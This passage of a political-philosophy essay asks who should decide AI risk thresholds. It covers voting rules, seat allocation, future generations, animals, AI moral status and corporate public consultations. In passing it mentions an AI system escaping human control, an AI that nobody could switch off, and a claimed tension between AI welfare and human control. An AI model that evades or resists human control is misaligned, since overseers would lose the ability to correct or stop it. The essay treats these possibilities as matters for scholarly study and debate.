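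A more basic objection applies to both versions. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that people who use the principle to defend global democracy have not specified what is wrong with being affected. For the extinction threshold, the answer is easy because the effect is death. The answer is harder for someone affected by the hospital threshold only because a stricter limit would make their chatbot less useful.

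The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a law coerces, rather than everyone it affects. Arash Abizadeh used it in 2008 to argue that foreigners are entitled to a say in a state's border laws. He argues that coercion restricts people's autonomy, so the state must justify it to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. This includes foreigners who never approach the border, because the law threatens them with force if they try to cross. Abizadeh concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded.

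Applied to AI, the principle has the odd result that people get a vote on a safety threshold only if it binds them, however much danger they face. If the United States forbade companies on its territory to train certain models, the law would bind Americans but would not order a farmer in Malawi to do anything. She would have no vote on it, even though the danger it addressed might kill her. A treaty that forbade such training everywhere would bind her and so give her a vote.

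National laws can also apply to foreigners abroad. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that states claim the right to prosecute them for counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. A law against using AI to attack Irish hospitals could similarly apply to anyone in the world.

Song defends a fourth rule, that the demos should follow state borders. She argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles would require a new demos for each decision, so people would spend most of their time arguing about who should vote. Political equality requires enforceable rights and a fair chance to influence decisions, which states can provide. Political equality also needs solidarity, since people who care about one another are more willing to listen and compromise. The political theorist David Miller bases this solidarity on shared national identity, whereas Song leaves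 open what produces it.

Goodin replies that borders are only a rough guide to what matters. People once had their most frequent, certain and far-reaching dealings with those who lived nearby, so it made sense for neighbours to vote together. That is less true today, and AI is an extreme case, because people on every continent can use a new model on the day a Californian company releases it. His reply weakens the case for borders based on who affects whom, but it is less effective against Song's point about solidarity, since people can affect one another deeply without trusting one another.

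| Rule | Extinction threshold | Threshold for attacks on one country's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All actually affected | Nobody can know until after the decision | Nobody can know until after the decision |
| All possibly affected | Every living person | Nearly every living person, if the target is unknown |
| All subjected | Everyone the threshold binds | Everyone the threshold binds |
| State-bounded demos | Each state's members, voting separately | Each state's members, voting separately |

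Song thinks states may not ignore outsiders. She suggests treaties that limit the harm states do to each other, forums of randomly selected citizens from the countries concerned, and Miller's proposal to let representatives of one country speak, but not vote, in another country's legislature. Irish representatives could then address the United States Congress before it decided how capable at hacking a model is allowed to be. A global assembly on AI could therefore fit her theory if it advised states but had no authority over them.

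### Does extinction risk settle who belongs?

The risk of extinction removes part of the boundary problem that smaller dangers raise. If everyone could die, the rule of possible effects includes every living person, and that answer stays the same from one decision to the next. Song's worry about constantly changing electorates therefore has less force here.

But the claim depends on the view that people should have a say because they are affected. Under the all-subjected principle, a purely national threshold for extinction risk would still have a national demos. Song would also keep separate electorates, because a common danger does not by itself create the trust or enforceable rights that she thinks democracy needs.

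*Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022) reports that Miller separates the question of who may take part from the questions of whom the decisions apply to and which decisions the body may make. The danger of extinction helps answer the first question but not the last. The same hacking ability that lets a model disable a hospital may also help an AI system escape human control, so someone has to decide whether a threshold for hacking belongs to a world assembly or a national one. People will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about membership.

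The claim is also wrong about the regional threshold, at least in its simple form. Attackers hit Ireland in 2021, but a safety threshold has to be in place before anyone knows which country they will choose. Any country whose hospitals use computers could be next, so the rule of possible effects again includes nearly everyone. A smaller demos makes sense only when the danger is tied to a known place, for example if one country proposes to let an AI system run its own electricity grid. For most cyber threats, people differ in how badly an attack would hurt them. A country with spare hospitals and good backups has less to fear than one with neither, so the remaining question is how much weight each person should have.

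### Equal votes or votes in proportion to stake

The usual rule is one person, one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. In their view, equal votes suit the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a national election. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule those who could lose much more.

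Song notes that under this principle Latin Americans might deserve more say than United States citizens in some American trade decisions. Similarly, patients in a country with fragile hospitals might deserve more say than most Californians over a Californian AI company's safety threshold for hacking.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the idea a precise form. Let *I* stand for how well a person's life goes, in terms of human flourishing and not just money. Let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* gets higher, so that helping badly off people counts for more. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, a person's vote has the weight

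|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the most weighted votes also has the highest total of *f*(*I*). The votes are weighted by how much each person gains or loses, so the winners' combined gain is larger than the losers' combined loss. A vote is still necessary because the weights measure how much people have at stake, not which option they prefer.

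Suppose *f* is the square root, and releasing a model would raise a poor farmer's life from 4 to 9 and a rich investor's from 100 to 121. The farmer's vote has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1 and the investor's 11 − 10 = 1, so their votes are equal even though the investor gains about four times as much. In this case proportionality favours the poor, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey intend.

Extinction reverses the result. If death counts as zero, the farmer stands to lose √4 = 2 and the investor √100 = 10, so the investor gets five times as many votes on whether humanity survives. Another function would change the ratio, but as long as *f* rises with how well a life goes, people with better lives have more to lose by dying and so get more votes. Few people would accept a world assembly that gave the rich extra votes because the poor had less to lose.

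Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a theory of justice should determine people's stakes, and such a theory could count every death as an equal loss. Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would then mean one person, one vote. That seems the best rule for extinction, because any ranking of whose survival matters most would be offensive and hard to measure.

The young have a similar claim to extra weight, since a 20-year-old normally has many more years to lose than an 80-year-old. In Bowman's volume, the philosopher Axel Gosseries examines arguments for giving older voters less weight and finds that they have some initial appeal but face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. Young people also have more to gain from AI, because someone who expects to live until 2085 would benefit longest from any medicine it helps to discover.

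If votes are weighted by how much people have at stake, rather than by how strongly they feel, the weights for people who expect to gain the most from AI will depend on forecasts. A patient with an incurable disease has an enormous stake in fast AI development if AI will produce a cure in five years, and a much smaller one if it will take fifty. Many of the best-known forecasts come from AI developers, so an optimistic developer could increase the voting power of people likely to support it, even if its forecast was mistaken.

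Applying the principle would also take a lot of work. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that the weights must be worked out separately for each pair of options. Five possible thresholds make ten pairs, so each person would need ten weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that the principle is not always easy to apply and offer it as a guide. For a regional threshold, a body could follow it roughly by keeping equal votes but requiring a separate majority among members from the most vulnerable countries. This would protect those with most to lose without estimating anyone's exact stake, though someone would still have to decide which countries qualified.

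### Dividing 1,000 seats

Weighting individuals equally produces a very different assembly from weighting states equally. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a world population of 8.30 billion in mid-2026. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 seats, with each result rounded to the nearest seat.

| Country | Population (millions) | By population | Equally among states | By square root of population |
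|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 178 | 5 | 46 |
| China | 1,413 | 170 | 5 | 45 |
| United States | 349 | 42 | 5 | 22 |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Dividing a 1,000-seat assembly equally among the 193 UN member states gives each state five seats, with 35 left over. A person in Tuvalu would have over 150,000 times as much representation as a person in India, and the 97 smallest states would hold a majority of the assigned seats with less than 4% of the world's people. Dividing seats by population treats individuals equally, but it gives India and China together more than a third of the assembly and leaves 67 member states, with about 85 million people in total, too small to round up to a single seat.

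A lottery of individuals avoids this last problem because it doesn't assign seats to countries. Those 85 million people would win about ten seats on average, though no one could predict which countries the members would come from. Tuvalu would still have a member in only about one in 900 assemblies.

The British scientist Lionel Penrose published a justification in 1946 for weighting countries' votes by the square root of their populations. He considered countries that each cast a single block vote. If voters choose independently and at random, the chance that one person's vote tips the national result falls with the square root of the population, so a voter in a country four times as large is half as likely to be decisive. Making each country's block vote proportional to the square root of its population therefore gives everyone about the same indirect influence.

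This reasoning does not apply to an assembly whose members vote as individuals, because there are no block votes to correct. It also fails if people in the same country tend to think alike, in which case weights closer to population are fairer. For an assembly of individuals, square-root weighting would be only a political compromise, like the European Parliament's rule that no member state has fewer than 6 seats or more than 96.

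For extinction risk, representation in proportion to population has the best case, because a Tuvaluan and an Indian face the same loss. Small nations may still know of dangers that others overlook, so the assembly could let them send non-voting speakers, as Miller suggests for legislatures.

The choice of units also determines who is left out. The population column includes everyone on Earth, but the other two cover only UN member states, so they exclude Taiwan's 23 million people, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

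Goodin (2010) argues in *Global democracy* that national democracies began by limiting the arbitrary power of rulers and making them accountable, and that equal votes came later. This is his reply to the many people who, he observes, dismiss a second UN chamber with seats allocated by population as wildly unrealistic. Global decisions about AI could develop in the same order, starting with a right to demand reasons from developers.

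### People whom a sample would miss

An assembly with a perfect division of seats could still omit large parts of the population. Children are the largest such group. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, enough for roughly 290 of the 1,000 seats. Yet nearly all citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to hear evidence and make recommendations, admit only adults or people close to adulthood.

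Leaving children out also moves seats between countries. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with about one in seven Japanese people. If organisers allocate seats by total population, Nigeria has 29 and Japan has 15. If they count only adults, Nigeria drops to about 20 and Japan rises to about 18. An adults-only assembly could correct this by allocating seats by total population and filling them with adults.

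Goodin suggests that guardians should represent people who cannot act for themselves, and should be close enough to know and care about their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents, the obvious candidates, are better than other adults at judging children's long-term political interests. They would spread children's share of power across the whole electorate, which is simple but leaves adults free to ignore children's interests. Children can also speak for themselves on some questions. In 2022 Ireland held an assembly on wildlife loss for 35 children aged 7 to 17, and a similar group could advise on AI even without a vote.

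Almost as many people lack internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. An assembly that recruited its members online would miss this mostly poor or rural group, which is entitled to more than a quarter of the seats. The organisers of a 2021 Global Assembly on climate change dealt with this by choosing 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local organisations then recruited people in person and helped them take part. This costs more than an online survey, and people who have never used AI would need more time to learn about it.

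War can make people hard to include even when organisers have enough money. The UN refugee agency counted 123 million people driven from their homes at the end of 2024, enough for about 15 seats. Organisers can recruit in many refugee camps and host cities. People who remain near the fighting are much harder to reach, and taking part in a foreign assembly could endanger them. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in 2024 that 473 million children lived in areas affected by conflict, a rough indication of this group's size.

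Exiles might speak for those who stayed behind. In Bowman's volume, the political theorist Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that anyone with a stake in how well their country does is entitled to some influence over it, and that exiles often have such a stake. But exiles may have left because they disagreed with their neighbours, and they no longer face the same dangers. An assembly that used exiles as substitutes would do better to report their seats separately, so that readers could check whether those seats had changed the result.

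## Future people, animals and AI systems

A safety threshold could matter a great deal to future people, animals and AI systems, but it is hard to include them in public input. Exiles can speak for the neighbours they left behind. People who will be born in 2150 cannot speak yet, animals never will, and nobody knows whether AI systems have any interests to speak about.

People's interests can count even if they have no vote. When parents separate, an English judge has to put the child's welfare first, although the child cannot vote. Similarly, those who set a threshold might have to weigh its effect on future people without letting anyone vote on those people's behalf.

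### Decisions that change who is born

The main philosophical obstacle to representing future people comes from Parfit. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large change in policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and therefore which children are born. In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* that Tännsjö quotes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Parfit compares two policies and supposes that after three centuries they would have produced entirely different populations.

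Suppose a government permits a risky kind of AI today, and people in 2400 have worse lives than people would have had under a stricter policy. They cannot complain that the decision made them worse off, because under the stricter policy different people would have been born instead of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought such a choice could still be wrong, even though it did not make the people who lived with the results worse off.

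Extinction makes the difficulty greater because, although it wrongs the living, the people who would have come after them never exist to be wronged. Tännsjö writes, "If there are no people then, clearly, there is no protest."

The problem arises only gradually, however, because a decision takes time to affect who is born. A child due next spring will be the same child whatever regulators decide this winter. Tännsjö accepts that ordinary concern for our descendants covers our children, their children and perhaps one or two generations more.

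He uses non-identity to defend the all-affected principle, which would be impossible to satisfy if it gave a say to people living centuries from now. He argues that our political decisions do not affect those people in the ordinary sense, so the principle does not require their participation. He still thinks it would be wrong to dispose of nuclear waste in a way that lowered the quality of later lives, but says the reason cannot be that it wrongs anyone in particular.

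Tännsjö would therefore have living people vote on what is morally right instead of on what serves their interests. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voters who all favour the present over the future share a bias, so the theorem gives little reason to trust their decisions about the distant future.

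Others think leaving future people out makes a decision less legitimate. According to the Blog of the APA (2025), published by the American Philosophical Association, the usual case for institutions that act on future people's behalf is that they would protect those people's rights, share costs and benefits more fairly between generations, and correct the neglect of people whose basic interests are at stake.

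Scholars also dispute whether the living govern the unborn. Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, reasons that people need a prior say in rules only if those rules govern them. He has argued elsewhere that present decisions do govern future people, who cannot authorise those decisions. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies that governing people requires authority they recognise in practice, not just imposing a burden on them. He thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over another. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman, 2023), he had already denied that legitimacy always requires including future generations in democratic decisions.

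Beckman's view is convincing for ordinary laws, since a later parliament can repeal them, but less so for an AI system that enforced its makers' values and that nobody could switch off. Such a system would come close to letting one generation govern the next. Extinction would leave nobody to govern, so future people's claim to a vote on extinction risk is weak, but it could still be wrong to ignore what extinction would prevent.

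### The same gamble with different people counted

The choice of whom to count can change a risk threshold enormously. Suppose that a successful AI system would add 20 years to the life of each living person, while failure would kill everyone and cost each of them 40 years. If *G* is the total gain from success and *L* the total loss from failure, the gamble is favourable when the risk of failure is below

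*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If only living people count, the limit is 20/(20 + 40), or one in three. Suppose that extinction would also make future people lose 100 times as much as the living, or 4,000 life-years per living person, and that future people would gain nothing from success. The limit then falls to 20/(20 + 4,040), or about 0.5%.

These numbers are illustrative. A multiple of 100 is modest, since it corresponds to about 3,300 more years of a world with ten billion people. The assumption that future people gain nothing is more questionable, and changing it has a large effect.

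| Whose life-years count | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Living and future people, with no future gain | 20 | 4,040 | 0.5% |
| Living and future people, with a future gain of 200 | 220 | 4,040 | 5% |
| Living and future people, with a future gain of 2,000 | 2,020 | 4,040 | 33% |

In the last row, future people, like the living, gain half as much from success as they lose from failure, so the limit returns to one in three. AI might also benefit future people by preventing other disasters. If humanity without AI faced a 10% chance of extinction from nuclear war or engineered disease, and a successful system removed that danger, the limit would be about 10% even if they gained nothing else.

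Those calculations compare building the system with never building it, but the public is more likely to face a choice between building it now and building it later. Suppose a delay takes one life-year on average from each living person and lowers the risk of failure by one percentage point. The living have 60 years ahead of them after a success and none after a failure, so the safer launch is worth only 0.6 years to them, and they should refuse the delay. If future people are counted too, the safer launch is worth at least 40 life-years per living person, so the delay is easily worthwhile. Large future gains from AI don't change this, because people born in 2150 would enjoy nearly the same benefits whether the system arrived in 2030 or 2035.

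In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks.

### Bostrom's argument for the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately counts only people who already exist, although he is best known as a philosopher for arguing that preventing extinction matters enormously because of all the people who could live in the future. From this "person-affecting" perspective, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing.

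His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If AI reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. If AI raised the average years remaining only from 40 to 60, his formula would give a limit of one in three, the same as in the first row of the table above.

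Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a success, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which that risk declines. The delay that gives the living the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With his death rates, 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it, the formula gives these delays:

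| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

The results depend heavily on leaving future people out. When a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months. It grows to more than 14 years if extinction would also deprive future people of 4,000 life-years for each person now alive, and waiting would not harm them.

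In Bostrom's later models, the rate of safety progress varies over time. He expects it to be fastest just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, because researchers can then test the actual system. He often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When the risk is uncertain, he recommends a policy that responds to safety tests rather than one that sets a fixed date. This supports a power to suspend deployment more than a power to slow research now.

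Living people also disagree with each other. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch generally suits them better. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. But he adds in a footnote that if the people with influence over deployment are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, each new group may find its own reasons to postpone the launch again. An assembly that left out hospital patients and very old people could make this mistake without noticing.

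Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that a pause might push research underground or become permanent. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online, he explains that he had planned to include an analysis focused on reducing existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks this disclaimer is too convenient. He argues that researchers are responsible for choosing which half of a problem to publish, especially if policymakers might act on it. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would require the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone built superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban.

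A different criticism applies even if only living people count, because many of them care what happens after they die. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic argued that existing people care strongly about humanity's future, citing nuclear waste rules that cover hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such measures than on benefits for current citizens, and often leave debts to later generations.

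Both are probably right, since people can care about the future without caring very much. Suppose someone minds the end of humanity as much as losing the remaining 40 years of her own life. If success would add 20 years to her life, this concern lowers the highest risk she should accept from 33% to 20%. If success would let her live for 1,400 years, it lowers the limit only from 97% to 94%. The criticism therefore depends on how strongly people care about humanity's future, and on whether they believe they could live for 1,400 years, or even want to. Asking them would give better evidence on both points than interpreting public budgets.

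### Proxies for future people

A proxy could also speak for future people. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren suggested in 1983 that legislatures reserve seats for representatives of posterity. Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay have tried institutions for future generations, according to the Blog of the APA, though most such bodies have had less power than a legislator.

Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the work of public bodies and recommend changes. The bodies must publish a response but can reject the advice if they give good reasons. Israel went further in 2001 by creating a commissioner with a limited power to delay bills by asking parliament for time to prepare an opinion. Parliament did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

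Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, argue that an ombudsman who cannot compel anyone is easier for governments to accept and fits better with democratic legitimacy, because elected representatives still make the decision. An AI ombudsman could similarly require a developer to explain how its threshold protected people born after 2100, but have no power to change the threshold.

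In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take future people's interests into account. The declaration is not legally binding and gives future people no votes. It defines future generations as those who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. This definition fits pollution better than extinction, because extinction would leave no one to inherit the planet.

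Giving proxies a vote would raise the question of who authorised them. Tännsjö objects that future people can never hold their representatives to account. Beckman answers that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without authorisation. Even if he is right, living people have to choose the proxies, and their choice could decide the result. If a 1,000-seat assembly reserved 100 seats for future people and those members voted together, they would decide any vote on which the other 900 split more evenly than 500 to 400. A government could appoint proxies who shared its view of AI, whether they expected fast development to benefit their grandchildren or feared extinction.

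Honest proxies would still need to decide which future people they represented. Tännsjö imagines a choice between a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If proxies speak only for those who will exist, they will approve of whichever future is chosen, because the people they represent would not otherwise exist. If they speak for everyone who might exist and each possible person has one vote, the larger, less happy population wins.

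Weighting the votes by how much each person would gain from being alive lets the happy ten billion win again. But a sufficiently huge population with lives barely worth living could still outvote them, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In Bowman's volume, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius finds that if "guardian angels" vote for future people, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Voters who reject that view would have good reason to feel that the proxies had introduced it covertly.

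### Arguing as an imagined descendant

Another method asks ordinary participants to take the perspective of future people. Future Design, a research programme led by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, has tested this in laboratories and towns. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues describe a game in which groups of three chose in turn between a smaller payment and a larger one that left less money for later groups. When one member had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, 60% of groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 28% when nobody had that role.

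The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used a similar method in 2015 to plan for 2060. Some groups of residents argued as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint plan. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the agreed measures came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060.

These results suggest that role-play can reduce people's bias towards the present. This would help with one weakness of Tännsjö's proposal, which relies on living voters to judge the future fairly. But the laboratory game did not include the hardest problems. The later groups were real people whose identities did not depend on the choice, and everyone knew that these groups wanted more money, whereas real descendants may have values that we cannot predict.

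The method has a more specific problem with extinction risk, because someone who imagines living in 2060 has already assumed that humanity survived until then. An assembly on AI could address this by asking participants to imagine two futures, one in which the system succeeded and one in which no humans survived. Participants would still vote as themselves, so the organisers would not need to decide who could authorise a proxy or how many votes the unborn deserved.

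### Animals and AI systems

Animals already exist, so the non-identity problem does not arise when we ask whether our choices harm them. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, and that wild animals should have something like sovereignty over their own territory. Under their proposal, animals would not vote, but humans who know an animal well can learn what it wants from its behaviour and take this into account in political decisions.

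A farmer can see from a hen's behaviour that she wants to bathe in dust, but no behaviour will show whether she would accept a 1% risk from an AI system that might make farming either kinder or more intensive. Counting animals' interests would not necessarily lower the risk threshold. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, so an advocate for farmed animals might think human extinction would prevent more suffering than it caused. Anyone who wants to count animals' interests therefore needs to say how much weight those interests should have against human lives. A separate study of how an AI system would affect animals could inform an assembly without setting that weight through the allocation of votes.

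Whether AI systems should count depends first on whether they have interests at all. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) cites several researchers who take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon have moral status, meaning that their wellbeing would matter for its own sake. It also describes an apparent conflict between AI wellbeing and human safety. The usual ways of reducing existential risk put an AI's goals and resources under human control, which might be bad for a system that could flourish independently. If such systems could suffer, a strict safety threshold might protect people while harming the AI.

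In Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules out AI systems as members of the demos. To qualify, a system would have to have moral status and meet certain standards of agency. They think it is uncertain whether any AI system ever will.

Philosophers can raise the interests of AI systems with the people who set thresholds by responding to ordinary consultations. Bradford Saad, with assistance from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, did this in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, though commenting on a report does not make anyone the representative of AI systems.

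Giving AI systems votes would create a problem that human elections do not have, because a developer can copy a model. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If every copy had a vote, a company could start a million copies, all trained to support its position, before a decision on its own safety threshold. If the copies had no votes but their interests counted equally, the company could still change the total by running more of them. A rule could instead require developers to investigate whether a model can suffer and to report the findings to the people who set its threshold.

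## What happened when the public was asked about AI

Since 2022, AI companies have put questions about their products to more than 90,000 people. Most were users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, who volunteered for an interview during a single week. In nearly all the exercises, the companies asked how a product should behave. Pollsters have asked more directly whether AI development should slow down, but their respondents had little time to think about it.

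### What the companies asked

| Convenor and year | Participants | Question | What the convenor did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | How to handle bullying and harassment in its virtual-reality worlds | Added a muting tool |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What rules a chatbot should follow | Trained an experimental model on the rules, and later gave Claude one of them |
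| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how chatbots engage with users | Published the results as input to its policies |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should personalise their help and interact with users | Published the results as input to its policies |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over 1,000 people around the world | Which answers a chatbot should give | Revised parts of its written rules for models |
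| Six companies with Stanford University, 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | What AI agents should be used for | Published the results without promising any change |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | What people hope for and fear from AI | Planned further research |

The figure for Meta's 2022 forum comes from Landemore, and the other figures for Meta come from the company's list. Landemore says the 2024 forum had more than 1,000 people, but Meta's list gives 887.

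Meta calls these events Community Forums. They use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed and now applies at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Polling firms recruit a sample meant to mirror each country's population. Participants answer a survey, study briefing materials, discuss them in online groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and question a panel of experts. Then they answer the survey again. Meta helps participants who need internet access or childcare.

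Meta says the 2022 forum on harassment played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. But Meta chooses the topics, and it develops the briefing materials with Stanford and other outside experts. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes public feedback as a complement to the advice the company already receives from experts and other stakeholders.

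Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, recruited about 1,000 Americans to draft an alternative. The participants submitted 1,127 statements online and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people.

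Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. Landemore reports that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's version. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But a few Anthropic employees wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, and they took advice only from Claude and several experts outside the company.

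OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which in 2023 gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a consultation, part of what it calls collective alignment. It asked people to rank possible chatbot answers and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt.

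### Hopes, fears and AI agents

The largest exercise was also the least representative. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of the chatbot. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the chatbot asked people what they would want AI to do if they had a magic wand, and then whether AI could develop in ways that conflicted with this vision or with their values. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

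The participants' most common worry, at 26.7%, was that AI was unreliable. Nearly 12% complained that it was too restricted, and only 6.7% raised existential risk, which included extinction and uncontrollable AI. Nobody asked the participants about the risk of extinction, so the other 93% did not necessarily accept it. Someone who wants help with her tax return may be thinking about wrong answers, even if a 1% chance of extinction would alarm her.

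The participants had also already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, as Anthropic acknowledges. About 23,000 of them (29%) lived in North America, which has about 5% of the world's people, and about 2,000 (2.5%) lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%. Anthropic used the results to plan a further study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing and to guide its research on the economic effects of AI.

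A forum in November 2025 covered a limited kind of risk. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how the lab brought together Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to consult people about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the companies.

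Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions, but they were open to riskier uses if the system had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. This resembles a safety threshold, since it links a level of danger to the protection that would make it tolerable. But the danger here falls mainly on the user, who can refuse to let an agent manage her savings but can't opt out of a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone else designed with AI help.

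Stanford and Meta ran another product forum that month, on AI wearables such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants weighed difficult trade-offs over sharing their data.

### Was anyone bound by the answers?

None of the companies in the table had to do what the participants said. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, the exercises reached only level 1, where the public informs the company's decision. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation "an important step" towards understanding what people expect, but does not commit Meta or its partners to acting on any of the findings.

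*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways governments deal with citizens: informing, consulting, involving and co-creating. It finds that most digital participation tools remain in the less accountable modes. The Paris Citizens' Assembly goes further, as a permanent body in which citizens and legislators draft proposals together. A company could do some of this by letting a panel write a clause of its safety framework, but the company would still control whether the clause took effect.

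No exercise in the table asked how much danger to society would be acceptable, either. In a separate project in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked about 1,000 Americans to rank their priorities for making AI safe. The ranking shows which dangers people want companies to tackle first, but not how much of any danger they would tolerate in return for AI's benefits.

Companies may have a practical reason for preferring questions about behaviour. Developers can retrain a chatbot in weeks if the public wants it to sound less certain, and still sell it, but a company might have to withhold its most valuable model if the public says that a 1% annual risk of catastrophe is too high. The question of acceptable risk is also much harder to answer, and a company that asked it would first have to publish an estimate of the risk.

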